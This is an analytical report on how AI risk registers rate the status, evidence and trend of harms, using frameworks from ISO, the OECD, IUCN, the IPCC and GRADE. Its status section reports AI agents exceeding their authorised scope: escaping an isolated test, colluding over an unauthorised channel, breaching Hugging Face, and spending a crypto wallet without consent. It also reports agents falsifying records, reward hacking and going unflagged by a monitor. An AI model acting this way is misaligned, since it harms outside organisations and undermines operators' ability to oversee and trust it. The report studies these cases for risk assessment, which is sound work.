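# Status, evidence and trend ratings in AI risk registers, and what they can and cannot show

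## What an AI risk register is and what its columns claim

A risk register is a record of identified risks, usually a table in which each row names a risk and the other columns hold ratings of it. A rating is the word, number or colour in one cell, such as "likely", 4, amber or "increasing". Organisations have long kept registers for building projects, oil wells, computer networks and public services. As AI systems have come into wide use, governments, AI developers and independent researchers have drawn up registers of the harms that AI is causing or might cause.

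Such a table is appealing mostly because it can be read in a minute. But a one-word entry may stand for a measured quantity, a panel's considered view or a guess, and all three look the same on the page. To tell them apart, a reader first needs to know what kind of claim each column makes, which depends on a few terms that different bodies use in different ways.

### Hazard, harm, incident and risk

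The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains a general vocabulary for risk management. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of the current edition, defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm" and a risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This definition of risk is wider than everyday usage because it includes good effects as well as bad ones, such as a service attracting far more users than planned. ISO defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in words or figures. That definition is too loose for a rating that anyone could later check, because likelihood then has to mean the probability that a defined event happens within a stated period.

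Discussions of AI harm tend to use risk in a narrower sense. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treat risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Their example is a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. The chemicals are the hazard and are the same wherever the plant is, but the risk depends on how many people live nearby.

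Perset and Aranda define harm by listing its forms: injury to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions for the OECD's incident reporting scheme.

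Sources disagree on whether an AI incident must involve actual harm. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a lethal dose and a pharmacist notices in time. Under the OECD's usage, which Perset and Aranda follow, this near miss is a hazard because nobody was harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, in line with the literature on industrial safety, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Two databases could therefore collect the same events and publish different numbers of "AI incidents". The OECD's usage is more convenient for reading a register because it separates harm that has happened from harm that might happen.

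That boundary matters more for AI registers than for most others. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article that explains the definitions, describes actual harm as a risk that has materialised. In ordinary project management, the manager usually moves a materialised risk from the register to a separate list of current problems. Public tables of AI harms often keep both in one list, so a harm that people are already suffering may sit directly above one that nobody has yet observed. Readers then have to rely on the status column alone to tell them apart.

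### The register of an ordinary organisation

ISO Guide 73, an older vocabulary from 2009, gives the standard definition of a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks". IADC Lexicon's *Risk Register*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, quotes it alongside several more demanding definitions. ISO's wording does not require any particular column, but the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers expects a brief description of each risk and its potential consequences, likelihood, priority, controls, remaining risk, current actions, review date and owner. Controls are the measures that limit the risk. ISO defines the owner as the person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage the risk.

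The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, applies this model to AI projects in public bodies. A team of technical, legal and operational staff first works through a list of questions to find out what could go wrong. It then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, and a workbook multiplies the two. The team compares the result with the organisation's risk appetite (how much risk its leaders are willing to take) and chooses a treatment. It can avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone better placed to bear it, or accept it. Because models, data and uses change, the team is supposed to repeat the exercise while the system is in service.

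Each likelihood level covers a range of probabilities. Level 1 is below 5%, level 2 is 5% to 20%, level 3 is 20% to 50%, level 4 is 50% to 80%, and level 5 is above 80%. The impact levels also have thresholds, at least for things a department can count. An invented row on these scales might look like this.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Controls | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
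| A model update takes an advice chatbot offline for about ten hours | 3 (20% to 50%) | 4 (8 to 24 hours of downtime) | 12 | Test every update; keep the previous version ready | Head of the advice service | Open |

Colleagues could challenge most of this row. One could object that the last six updates caused no trouble, or that the previous version takes a day to restore, and the head of the advice service would have to answer. However, the likelihood scale does not give a period for its percentages, so the team would have to add one, such as "during the next year", before anybody could compare the estimate with what happened.

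In an organisational register, the last column gives the risk's status, typically "open", "mitigated", "accepted" or "closed". These words describe how the risk is being handled, and they mix two aspects of the handling. SafetyCulture, a company that sells workplace safety software, separates the treatment option (mitigate, accept, transfer or avoid) from the treatment status (not started, in progress or complete). Neither shows whether the harm has occurred. A risk can stay open for ten years without causing any harm, and a manager can close one just because the project has ended.

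### A public table of AI harms

The Longterm Wiki, a website about AI and the long-term future, uses "status" in a different sense. This report will use the tables under "Current Risks" on its page "Risk Activation Timeline Model" as the main example from here on. In these tables, status is a claim about whether a harm is occurring now, is possible now, or is neither.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small organisation that works on forecasting and estimation, made the wiki. Its leader, Ozzie Gooen, has said that language models write all of it, with heavy use of Anthropic's Claude Code. He described the project as early and experimental, and as an attempt to represent roughly the median view among longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future. He also warned that a percentage or letter grade without a citation might well be a guess by Claude. The specimen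 table is therefore useful for studying how such tables are put together, but it is not evidence about the harms it lists.

One of the tables covers what the page calls structural risks, which come from the way a whole society adopts AI. Misuse risks come from people who set out to do damage, and technical risks come from systems that malfunction. The table has four rows, and four columns in addition to the name of the risk. The grid below keeps that layout but replaces each of the wiki's entries with the question an entry there would have to answer.

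| Risk | Status | Current Evidence | Impact Scale | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic erosion | Are people now worse at telling true claims from false ones because of AI? | Which surveys or experiments bear on this? | How many people, and how badly misled? | Is accuracy or trust falling, and since when? |
| Economic displacement | Have people lost paid work to AI? | Which employment data separate AI from other causes? | How many jobs, or how much income? | Do more people lose work each year? |
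| Attention manipulation | Do AI systems now steer people's attention against their interests? | Which studies compare people with and without such systems? | How many users, and for how many hours? | Is the effect growing, or only the number of users? |
| Dependency formation | Have people or firms lost the ability to manage without AI? | Which tests measured performance once the tool was gone? | Which skills, and in how many people? | Is the loss spreading or deepening? |

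Each question in the Status column is about harm from AI. A fall in trust or a rise in screen time alone would not support an entry, since either could have happened without AI. The wiki's entries have to be checked against that standard cell by cell.

The most conspicuous difference from the organisational register is that this table has no likelihood column. Even when a harm is already under way, and it makes little sense to ask how likely it is to occur, its future course is uncertain. When a status cell marks a harm as merely possible, the reader cannot tell whether the author means a 2% chance or a 70% chance. The table also has no columns for controls or an owner, so it does not show what anyone is doing about a risk or who should revise the row when the facts change. The companion tables for misuse and technical risks have other columns in place of Trend, so a reader cannot compare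 all the risks on the page in the same respects.

The rows are also unusual. Epistemic erosion, for example, is not an event with a start, an end and a duration in hours, as the chatbot failure above is. Perset and Aranda partly allow for slow harms. Their definition of an incident covers a "series of events", and they observe that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Some of the structural risks fit their list of harms fairly easily. Psychological damage from attention manipulation would count as harm to health, for example, and lost income as harm to property. Dependency formation is harder to place, since a person who has forgotten how to do a task may suffer no harm until the tool fails. For risks like these, whoever writes the register has to decide what would count as an occurrence before any of the columns has a definite meaning.

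### Nominal, ordinal and ratio scales

Columns also differ in how much information their entries carry, which limits how a reader can use them. A nominal scale only sorts things into kinds. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* divides risks into nine categories, including financial, fairness and security risks, and none ranks above another. An ordinal scale ranks entries without measuring the distance between them, so an impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. On a ratio scale, such as money lost in pounds, zero means none, so a loss of £40,000 is twice a loss of £20,000.

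The toolkit's levels are ordinal, and even in this well-documented scale the step from level 2 to level 4 has no fixed size. The upper limit for downtime rises from 4 hours to 24, a factor of six. The limit for financial loss rises from £50,000 to £1 million, a factor of twenty, and the limit for staff turnover rises from 2% to 8%, a factor of four. In the same table, morale goes from a "slight decrease" to a "significant decrease", which cannot be expressed as a factor.

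In the specimen table, Status is ordinal if its entries mark stages towards a harm, from not yet possible, through possible, to occurring. (Statuses in an organisational register are nominal, since "accepted" is neither more nor less than "mitigated".) Current Evidence can hold a finding, an evidence rating or both. A finding, such as a survey result, is not a position on a scale, although the figure in it may well be on a ratio scale. An evidence rating, such as "weak" or "strong", is an ordinal judgement of how well the findings support a claim, not of how bad the harm is. If a cell gives a finding without a rating, readers have to judge the strength of the evidence themselves.

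Impact Scale is ordinal when it holds levels such as "moderate" and "severe". An entry that gives the number of people affected is on a ratio scale, and a column that mixes both kinds of entry cannot be put in order without further assumptions. Trend is ordinal when it gives only a direction, since "falling", "steady" and "rising" form an order. A measured rate of change, such as 3,000 more jobs lost each year than the year before, is on a ratio scale, but only if the author specifies the quantity and the period.

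### Four purposes

The Canada School of Public Service's *Risk Management Essentials* (2022), which includes a template for government departments, advises staff to define a register's scope and objective before filling it in. AI registers serve four main purposes, and the same word can mean different things depending on the purpose.

An organisational register helps a body run its own systems, so its readers can act on it and its owners are accountable for it. A national register helps a government prepare for emergencies across a whole country, so it compares AI with floods, pandemics and attacks. A developer's register covers the models that one company builds. Its most important rating is often whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or restrict use.

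A public reference table, such as the specimen, is meant to inform whoever reads it. It doesn't trigger spending or safeguards, and usually nobody has a duty to correct it. A wrong entry can stand for years and be copied into other documents, while one in the chatbot register would cause trouble for the head of the advice service within months. Readers of a public table are also the least able to question the person who rated the risk, so the table has to include more of the justification, namely the sources, dates and definitions that an organisation's staff could have supplied in conversation.

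## Status: whether a harm is happening, possible or only feared

A Status entry such as "Active" can mean any of four things, and the word alone doesn't show which one the author meant. For example, an author who marks telephone fraud with cloned voices "Active" may mean that people are losing money to it. The author may instead mean that it has happened only in a test, in which researchers let a system telephone volunteers and some of them gave away their account details. Or the author may know only that software can imitate a voice well enough to fool a listener, and infer that a system could commit the fraud. Finally, the author may mean that the conditions for the fraud exist, such as cheap cloning tools and banks that identify customers by voice.

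Each claim needs different evidence. A claim of harm needs a victim and a traced connection to an AI system. A claim about behaviour needs a record of what the system did and what its instructions were. A test result can support a claim about capability. A developer that announces a model has reached a capability threshold is making only this kind of claim. A claim about conditions needs evidence of who has access to the system outside the laboratory, which safeguards are running, and who would gain from getting round them.

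The four claims can become true in different orders. The conditions for a harm can exist before the capability does, as when banks could identify customers by voice before any software could imitate one. The capability can also exist without the conditions, as when a developer has a capable model that nobody outside the company can use. But if a system has harmed someone, then the system was capable of the behaviour, the behaviour happened and the conditions allowed it, even if nobody had noticed beforehand. One confirmed harm can therefore overturn several earlier judgements at once.

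### "Active", "Partially active" and "Beginning"

The specimen table uses all three of these words, and none of them distinguishes between the four claims. "Partially active" is the hardest to interpret. It could mean that the harm affects only some groups, that it has appeared in a mild form, or that the author is only half convinced. The last is a judgement about evidence and does not belong in a Status column. "Beginning" implies that the harm was absent until recently and that more of it is coming. Applied to economic displacement, for instance, it would commit the author to a rough start date and a forecast, and the forecast belongs under Trend.

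The specimen's entry for reward hacking has a different fault, because it reports a behaviour but no harm. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known early case in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course. This harmed nobody. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating when it evaluated recent models. Those findings establish the behaviour beyond reasonable doubt. A claim of harm would need further evidence, such as a company that lost money because a coding program had made faulty software pass its tests.

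Some official definitions now treat behaviour separately from harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. The definition does not require anyone to be hurt. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so an agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page is outside the definition, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out. That boundary would help someone compiling a register decide whether an event belongs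 under misuse or technical failure.

A register that recorded only events reportable under European rules would leave out some incidents. The code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In one such incident, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with their posts, an event that fits neither category cleanly.

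### The IUCN Red List

Conservation biologists have had to define status words for thousands of species about which they know very different amounts. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments and conservation organisations, publishes the Red List, an inventory of species by their risk of extinction. Its rule book, *IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria*, has nine categories: Extinct, Extinct in the Wild, Critically Endangered, Endangered, Vulnerable, Near Threatened, Least Concern, Data Deficient and Not Evaluated. A species counts as Endangered if it meets any one of five criteria and does not qualify for a more severe category. In slightly simplified form, they are:

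- The population has fallen, or is on course to fall, by at least 50% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. The figure is 70% for a past fall whose causes are understood, reversible and over.
- The species' range is under 5,000 square kilometres, or the area it occupies is under 500, and at least two further signs of trouble are present, such as continuing decline and severe fragmentation.
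- Fewer than 2,500 mature individuals remain and their number is declining, either by at least 20% within five years or two generations, or more slowly in a population with a vulnerable structure.
- Fewer than 250 mature individuals remain.
- A quantitative analysis puts the probability of extinction in the wild at 20% or more within twenty years or five generations, whichever is longer, up to a limit of a hundred years.

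Assessors can use the numbers without perfect data, since they may estimate or infer a decline. The numbers also show where two assessors disagree. If one thinks a frog population has halved and the other thinks it has fallen by a third, both know which survey would settle the matter. But two people who disagree about whether a harm is "Partially active" have no such survey to look for.

Under the rule book, assessors move a species to a more threatened category without delay, but they move it to a less threatened one only after it has gone at least five years without meeting the criteria for its current category. If the original listing was a mistake, they correct it at once.

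Three of IUCN's nine categories can look alike to a casual reader. Least Concern means that assessors applied the criteria and the species did not come close to meeting them. Data Deficient means that assessors tried but knew too little about the species' numbers or distribution to reach a result. Not Evaluated means that nobody has assessed the species. IUCN separates them because an unstudied beetle may be plentiful or may be down to its last hundred individuals. If it were listed under Least Concern, readers would think it was safe, and anyone deciding where to send a survey team would pass over it. Readers can likewise mistake an unassessed AI risk for a low one if it is missing from a table of harms or has a blank status cell.

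The Red List is a model only for method, because most of its categories grade the risk of extinction, a future event, whereas an AI status column mainly describes the present.

### Three hard cases

A slow harm may have no clear start date. The Red List deals with gradual decline by comparing a quantity at two points in time, and a register could do the same. For loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI to read scans, its author might decide in advance that the harm counts as occurring once doctors' unaided accuracy has dropped by a tenth over five years. The tenth is arbitrary, as IUCN's 50% is, but readers can see it and argue with it. The date in the register is then the date of the finding, and the harm will have started earlier.

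This method fails if nobody measured the doctors' accuracy five years ago. It also doesn't show what caused any decline. Assessors can list a species as Endangered without knowing why it is disappearing, but attributing a decline in the doctors' accuracy to AI would also require a comparison with similar doctors who worked without it.

When a capability has been shown only in simulation, the first thing to check is what the testers told the system to do. If they told it to attack a simulated company and it succeeded, they showed that it can do so. If they gave it some other task and it attacked the company anyway, they also observed it attacking without being told to. Neither result is a harm, because the system affected only a simulation. The OECD's incident monitor, which relies on machine-written summaries of press reports, applies the same distinction between actual and possible harm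 to warnings. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) labels OpenAI's warning a hazard, not an incident.

A harm's status can also depend on the setting in which a model is tested. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into computer infrastructure during a hacking test. OpenAI reported that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A status based on the test without these would exaggerate the danger from the public product, but considering only that product would miss what can happen inside the company.

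Status is hardest to rate when nobody is looking for the harm. OpenAI now publishes a list of incidents in which its agents exceeded their permissions. The list had 19 entries by October 2026, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report that draws on Fortune. Most of the incidents took place in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. On 26 June, for example, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and paid for something with it without the owner's consent, and OpenAI didn't discover this until September. In another case, a model got round a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second AI model that was checking the answers did not consistently flag the intrusion.

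For about three months, the wallet's owner had a grievance that no register could have shown. A lack of reports is reassuring only to the extent that someone was looking where the harm would appear.

### AI agents outside their authorised scope, before and after July 2026

The risk that AI agents will knowingly act outside the limits of their task has recently changed status. The best public record from before the change is METR's catalogue, which listed 44 incidents as of June 2026. METR began the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own evaluations and two from companies that asked not to be named. The other 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use.

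The behaviour was therefore well established by June. But none of the 44 cases involved an agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR graded the incidents by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived, so its catalogue shows little about damage. METR also warned that companies might have missed or withheld much worse cases. The first reports of damage came from users. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), dated 12 July, classes press accounts of deleted files as an incident. This is evidence of harm, but it rests on developers' complaints in the press and a machine-written summary of them.

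By then a more serious event was under way. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. The investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, had access to more than a thousand transcripts. They relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read them, so the numbers are estimates.

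The damage was real but limited. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content they reached was five datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on their test, so reward hacking has now harmed a company, although the specimen's entry gives no evidence of such harm.

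| Claim | What the public record supported in June 2026 | What it supported after the August reports |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour has occurred | Yes, in tests and probably in real use | Yes, with hundreds of agents acting together |
| A system could do it | Individual agents could overreach and deceive | Agents could also escape isolation and breach another company |
| The conditions exist | Largely unknown outside the companies | Yes, inside OpenAI since at least May |
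| Someone is being harmed | Not established | Yes, an outside organisation |

The claim about harm changed most clearly. The claim about capability also changed, partly because of the break-in and partly because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. METR's earlier catalogue included no comparable success.

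The conditions had been in place for weeks before outsiders learned of them. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May. It says an internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time, but that the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several signs. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach.

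Whether OpenAI should have recognised these conditions is now a matter for a court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI stresses that it had tested the environment and that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own security alert on 19 July led to the discovery.

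The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. A register that had put "no known harm to outsiders" in this row on 14 July would have been wrong, though its author had good grounds for the entry. Readers can allow for this delay in disclosure only if the entry is dated.

Later events give no reason to think the risk has gone away. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run went on for two more hours. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, compared with the 27 cases it had made public. Losing control of an agent is not the same as a successful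 attack, and no court has tested the allegations. Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their own systems, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

The same event can justify different statuses in different rows of a register. OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot", which fits a row about humans permanently losing control of AI, because there the breach is evidence of what might happen. In a row about agents exceeding their authority, the breach is an instance of the harm.

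### Status words with entry and exit conditions

A usable vocabulary needs rules for when a harm enters and leaves each status. The vocabulary below builds on the four claims and borrows two features from IUCN: separate terms for lack of knowledge and a delay before a status is lowered. The twelve-month periods are a choice, and are much shorter than IUCN's five years because developers replace AI models so often.

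| Status | Entry condition | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|
| Not assessed | Nobody has checked the risk against the conditions below | Someone completes the check and dates it |
| Undetermined | Someone has checked, but the findings do not settle which of the conditions below holds | New findings settle it |
| Hypothetical | Someone has described a route to harm, and adequate tests or searches show that a necessary capability or condition is missing | The missing element appears; or new systems make the tests out of date, and the entry becomes Undetermined |
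| Possible | A test has shown the capability in an existing system, and the conditions for harm exist outside the test | Someone records the behaviour or a harm; or a safeguard removes one of the conditions and withstands testing |
| Observed | A system has shown the behaviour named in the row, in a test or in use, and nobody has traced a harm to it | Someone traces a harm to it; or twelve months of adequate monitoring find no new case |
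| Occurring | Someone has traced a harm from the past twelve months to an AI system; for a slow harm, a measured quantity has crossed a line set in advance | Twelve months of adequate monitoring find no new harm; for a slow harm, the quantity stays on the safe side of the line for that long |
| Ceased | The risk was Occurring and has met that exit condition | A new harm appears; or monitoring stops, and the entry becomes Undetermined |

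Monitoring is "adequate" if it would probably have caught a case had there been one. OpenAI's checks in June 2026 would have failed that standard, because the company did not find the payment from the wallet until September. If twelve months pass without adequate monitoring, an entry rated Occurring becomes Undetermined rather than Ceased.

Under these conditions, the row for agents that exceed their authority would read "Occurring, as of November 2026", with the Hugging Face breach as its evidence. Even if agents did no further damage, the row could not move to "Ceased" before July 2027.

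## Evidence: what supports a rating and how strongly

A harm can be rated Occurring only if someone has traced it to an AI system. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a particular study has done that, and they should be able to check in the Current Evidence column. A good entry separates what a study found, how strong the finding is, how relevant it is to the harm named in the row, and how large that harm is.

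Suppose researchers send 2,000 bank employees imitation phishing messages, half written by people and half by a language model. Of the employees who receive a human-written message, 9% click on the link, compared with 12% of those who receive a model-written one. The strength of this finding depends on how the researchers ran the experiment, for instance whether they assigned the messages at random. Its relevance is limited because the harm is theft, and a click is only a step towards it. The size of the harm depends on facts that the experiment did not measure, such as how many messages criminals send and how much they steal each time.

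The evidence can be strong that a harm occurs but weak on how common or severe it is. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. If a register rated the evidence for these harms simply as "strong" or "weak", the rating would be wrong about part of it.

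A harm can be large even when the evidence for it is weak. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a hundred. Researchers who follow 50 users have about a 60% chance of seeing no cases (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). If they follow 500 users, the chance is below 1%. If both studies found no cases, only the larger one would give a reason to think the problem is rare.

### Two figures without a study

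The specimen table's entry for spear phishing (sending fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient) is "82% higher believability". The wiki attributes the figure to an IBM report, but no IBM report containing it has been found, nor has any other study that supports it. The number may have a real source, but until someone identifies it, the cell contains no usable finding.

Even with a source, the entry would be hard to interpret. If 10% of people believe a message written by a person, "82% higher" could mean that 18.2% believe the AI's version, or 92% if the figure refers to percentage points. "Believability" could be a score on a questionnaire or a count of clicks. The closest finding in Bengio and colleagues' summary is that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing people's beliefs. That finding is about persuasion in general, and equal effectiveness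 is a much weaker claim than an 82% advantage. Even without such an advantage, AI could make fraud worse by letting criminals write more messages at lower cost.

The entry for dependency formation is "60% productivity loss when tools unavailable". It has no source, and no supporting study has been found. Ozzie Gooen's warning about uncited percentages on the wiki applies to it.

Even if the 60% figure is accurate, it may not be evidence of dependency. A clerk might process 100 forms a day before her office buys an AI tool and 250 with it. If the tool fails and she goes back to 100, her output falls by 60%, but she has lost no skill. The figure measures only how useful the tool was. Dependency would show up as a drop below her original 100, to 70 for example. Detecting it would take the same kind of baseline and comparison group as for the doctors who read scans with AI.

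Bengio and colleagues report early signs that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. This would justify an entry in this row such as "early evidence of weaker critical thinking", with the underlying studies named, but not a percentage.

When a register's author finds an unsupported number, replacing it with "No supporting study found" and the date of the search is more useful than leaving the cell blank, because the next person will know where to start.

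### The IPCC's scheme: evidence and agreement

Once a cell contains real findings, somebody has to judge how strong they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has made such judgements about thousands of claims. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a common procedure for making them.

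The assessors start with a specific claim and rate the evidence for it as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. The assessors then rate the degree of agreement as "low", "medium" or "high".

Each team derives a level of confidence from these two judgements, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could reach different levels from the same pair of judgements. Each team therefore has to write a traceable account, which explains what evidence it weighed, which standards it applied and how it reconciled conflicting results.

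When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors write "limited evidence, low agreement" instead of assigning a confidence level. They may use "low confidence" for some other claims, but only in areas of major concern and with an explanation. This prevents readers from mistaking a subject that nobody understands for one that experts have examined and found doubtful.

Confidence is also separate from likelihood. The IPCC has seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100%). "Likely" means at least 66%. Authors should use these terms only when they have high or very high confidence in the probability. They should not write "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, when they mean that they don't know.

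The guidance also ties the precision of a statement to what the authors know. If they know the direction of an effect but not its size, they can express confidence in the direction only. If they can defend a range, they may give one. They give a full probability distribution only when data or a formal survey of experts supports it.

Two claims show how the IPCC scheme would apply to AI. The first is that AI agents sometimes act outside their authorised scope. METR's tests, the companies' own disclosures and the investigation of the Hugging Face breach all support this, and nobody involved disputes it. The IPCC guidance allows a claim to be stated as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, so a register could state this one that way. The second claim is that language models make it substantially easier for a beginner to produce a dangerous virus. Few studies have tested this in a laboratory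 and experts disagree, so the entry would be "limited evidence, low agreement", without a confidence level.

For AI, agreement is the harder of the two judgements. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) found that experts interpret the existing evidence differently. Some thought the worst risks were decades away, while others expected severe dangers within a few years. When views differ this much, whoever chooses the panel can largely decide the rating. A register would need a panel that includes both groups and a record of where its members disagreed. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest asking members to write down their own assessments before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident. The specimen table cannot have an agreement rating of this kind because no panel discussed it.

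Another difficulty is that the evidence may not be independent. Much of what outsiders know about the most capable models comes from the companies that built them, or from researchers given access by those companies. Five papers that test the same model with the same set of questions are closer to one line of evidence than to five. AI findings also go out of date in a way that most climate findings do not. A test from 2025 may describe a model that its developer has since withdrawn, whereas a temperature record from 1990 still describes the same atmosphere. An AI version of the scheme would need to list the name and date of the model tested alongside each finding.

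### GRADE: a starting level and reasons to move it

Medicine has a more rule-bound scheme called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates the certainty of estimates of a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low.

Before rating anything, reviewers have to decide what they want to be certain of. *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, by Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, gives the definition in use since 2017: certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. The threshold might be zero effect or the smallest effect that would matter to a patient. Reviewers can therefore have high certainty that a drug has some effect but low certainty that the effect is large enough to make the drug worth taking.

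The type of study sets the starting level. Randomised controlled trials start at high and non-randomised studies of treatments start at low, according to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a recent restatement of the scheme. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the treatment, so any other differences between the groups should be due to luck. In a non-randomised study, the people who received the treatment may have been younger or healthier to begin with. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that critics have questioned giving trials a higher starting level.

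Reviewers then move the rating down for any of five reasons:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies could have distorted the results.
- Imprecision: the studies had too few participants or events to pin the effect down.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree without a good explanation.
- Indirectness: the studies looked at different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
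- Publication bias: researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished. A set of small studies with industry funding should raise suspicion.

Reviewers can also raise a rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would all have made it look smaller, so that the real effect is probably at least as big as the one observed. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* is an example of the procedure. None of its included studies was randomised, so every rating began at low, and two reviewers made their assessments independently.

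The result goes into a table that is, in effect, a better-designed risk register. HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a forum post that quotes the summary points of another paper in the series, lists the table's contents as the size of the effect, the certainty of the evidence, and the reasons for moving the rating up or down. A reader who disagrees with a "low" rating can therefore see which step to dispute.

For AI, GRADE would work only on some kinds of claim. It suits claims that AI tools raise or lower something, such as doctors' accuracy or beginners' success, because researchers can compare people who have the tool with people who don't. It does not suit claims that an event has happened, such as agents breaking into Hugging Face, because server logs and transcripts are enough to establish them without a randomised trial. GRADE also has no natural starting level for tests of a model on its own, such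 as exam questions about biology, because they do not compare people with and without AI.

An AI version would also need people to agree on the smallest effect that matters. Doctors can ask patients how much pain relief makes a treatment worthwhile. It is much less obvious how much an AI system would have to raise a beginner's chance of making a dangerous virus before a government should act, and the answer presumably depends on how many people would try.

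### A trial of beginners in a biology laboratory

At least one randomised trial has addressed that question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

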